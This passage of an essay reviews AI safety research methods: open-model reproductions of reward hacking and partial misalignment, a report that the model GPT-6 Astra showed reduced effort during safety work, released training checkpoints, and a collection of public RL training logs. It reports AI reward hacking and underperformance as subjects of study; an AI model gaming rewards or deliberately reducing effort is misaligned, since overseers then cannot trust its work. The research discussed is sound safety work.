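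The results from Golechha and colleagues also support the best objection to their approach. Open models reproduced the hacking but only part of the misalignment, and without Anthropic's training setup, outsiders can't tell whether the models, the environments or the documents are responsible. Golechha and colleagues admit that safety researchers, unlike biologists who can compare a mouse with a human patient, don't yet know what their target model will look like. Their reproduction also started from a failure that a laboratory had already reported. Cheap experiments are good at explaining known failures, but people discovered GPT-6 Astra's reduced effort because they were using the model every day for real safety research.

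Open long runs also reduce the gap, since anyone can search them for unreported changes. *Inherited, Not Invented* did this with Olmo 3's checkpoints. *BODHI* releases intermediate checkpoints from its own training runs on mathematics and mazes, so that others can compare more than the final models. These checkpoints are much more useful than logs, because researchers can apply tests devised years later to each saved stage of the run.

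Public logs are more plentiful, and *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) collected 150 reinforcement learning runs from more than 20 public projects to test whether language models can predict the rest of a training run. Conventional curve fitters improved when given more of each run. For example, the error ratio of LC-PFN fell from 0.83 when given the first fifth of a run to 0.59 when given half. But the collection includes only runs that completed at least 98 per cent of their planned budget. Researchers usually stop a run that has collapsed, so this rule probably excludes many of the late failures that forecasters most want to predict. Projects could correct this with little effort by also publishing the logs of runs they abandoned.
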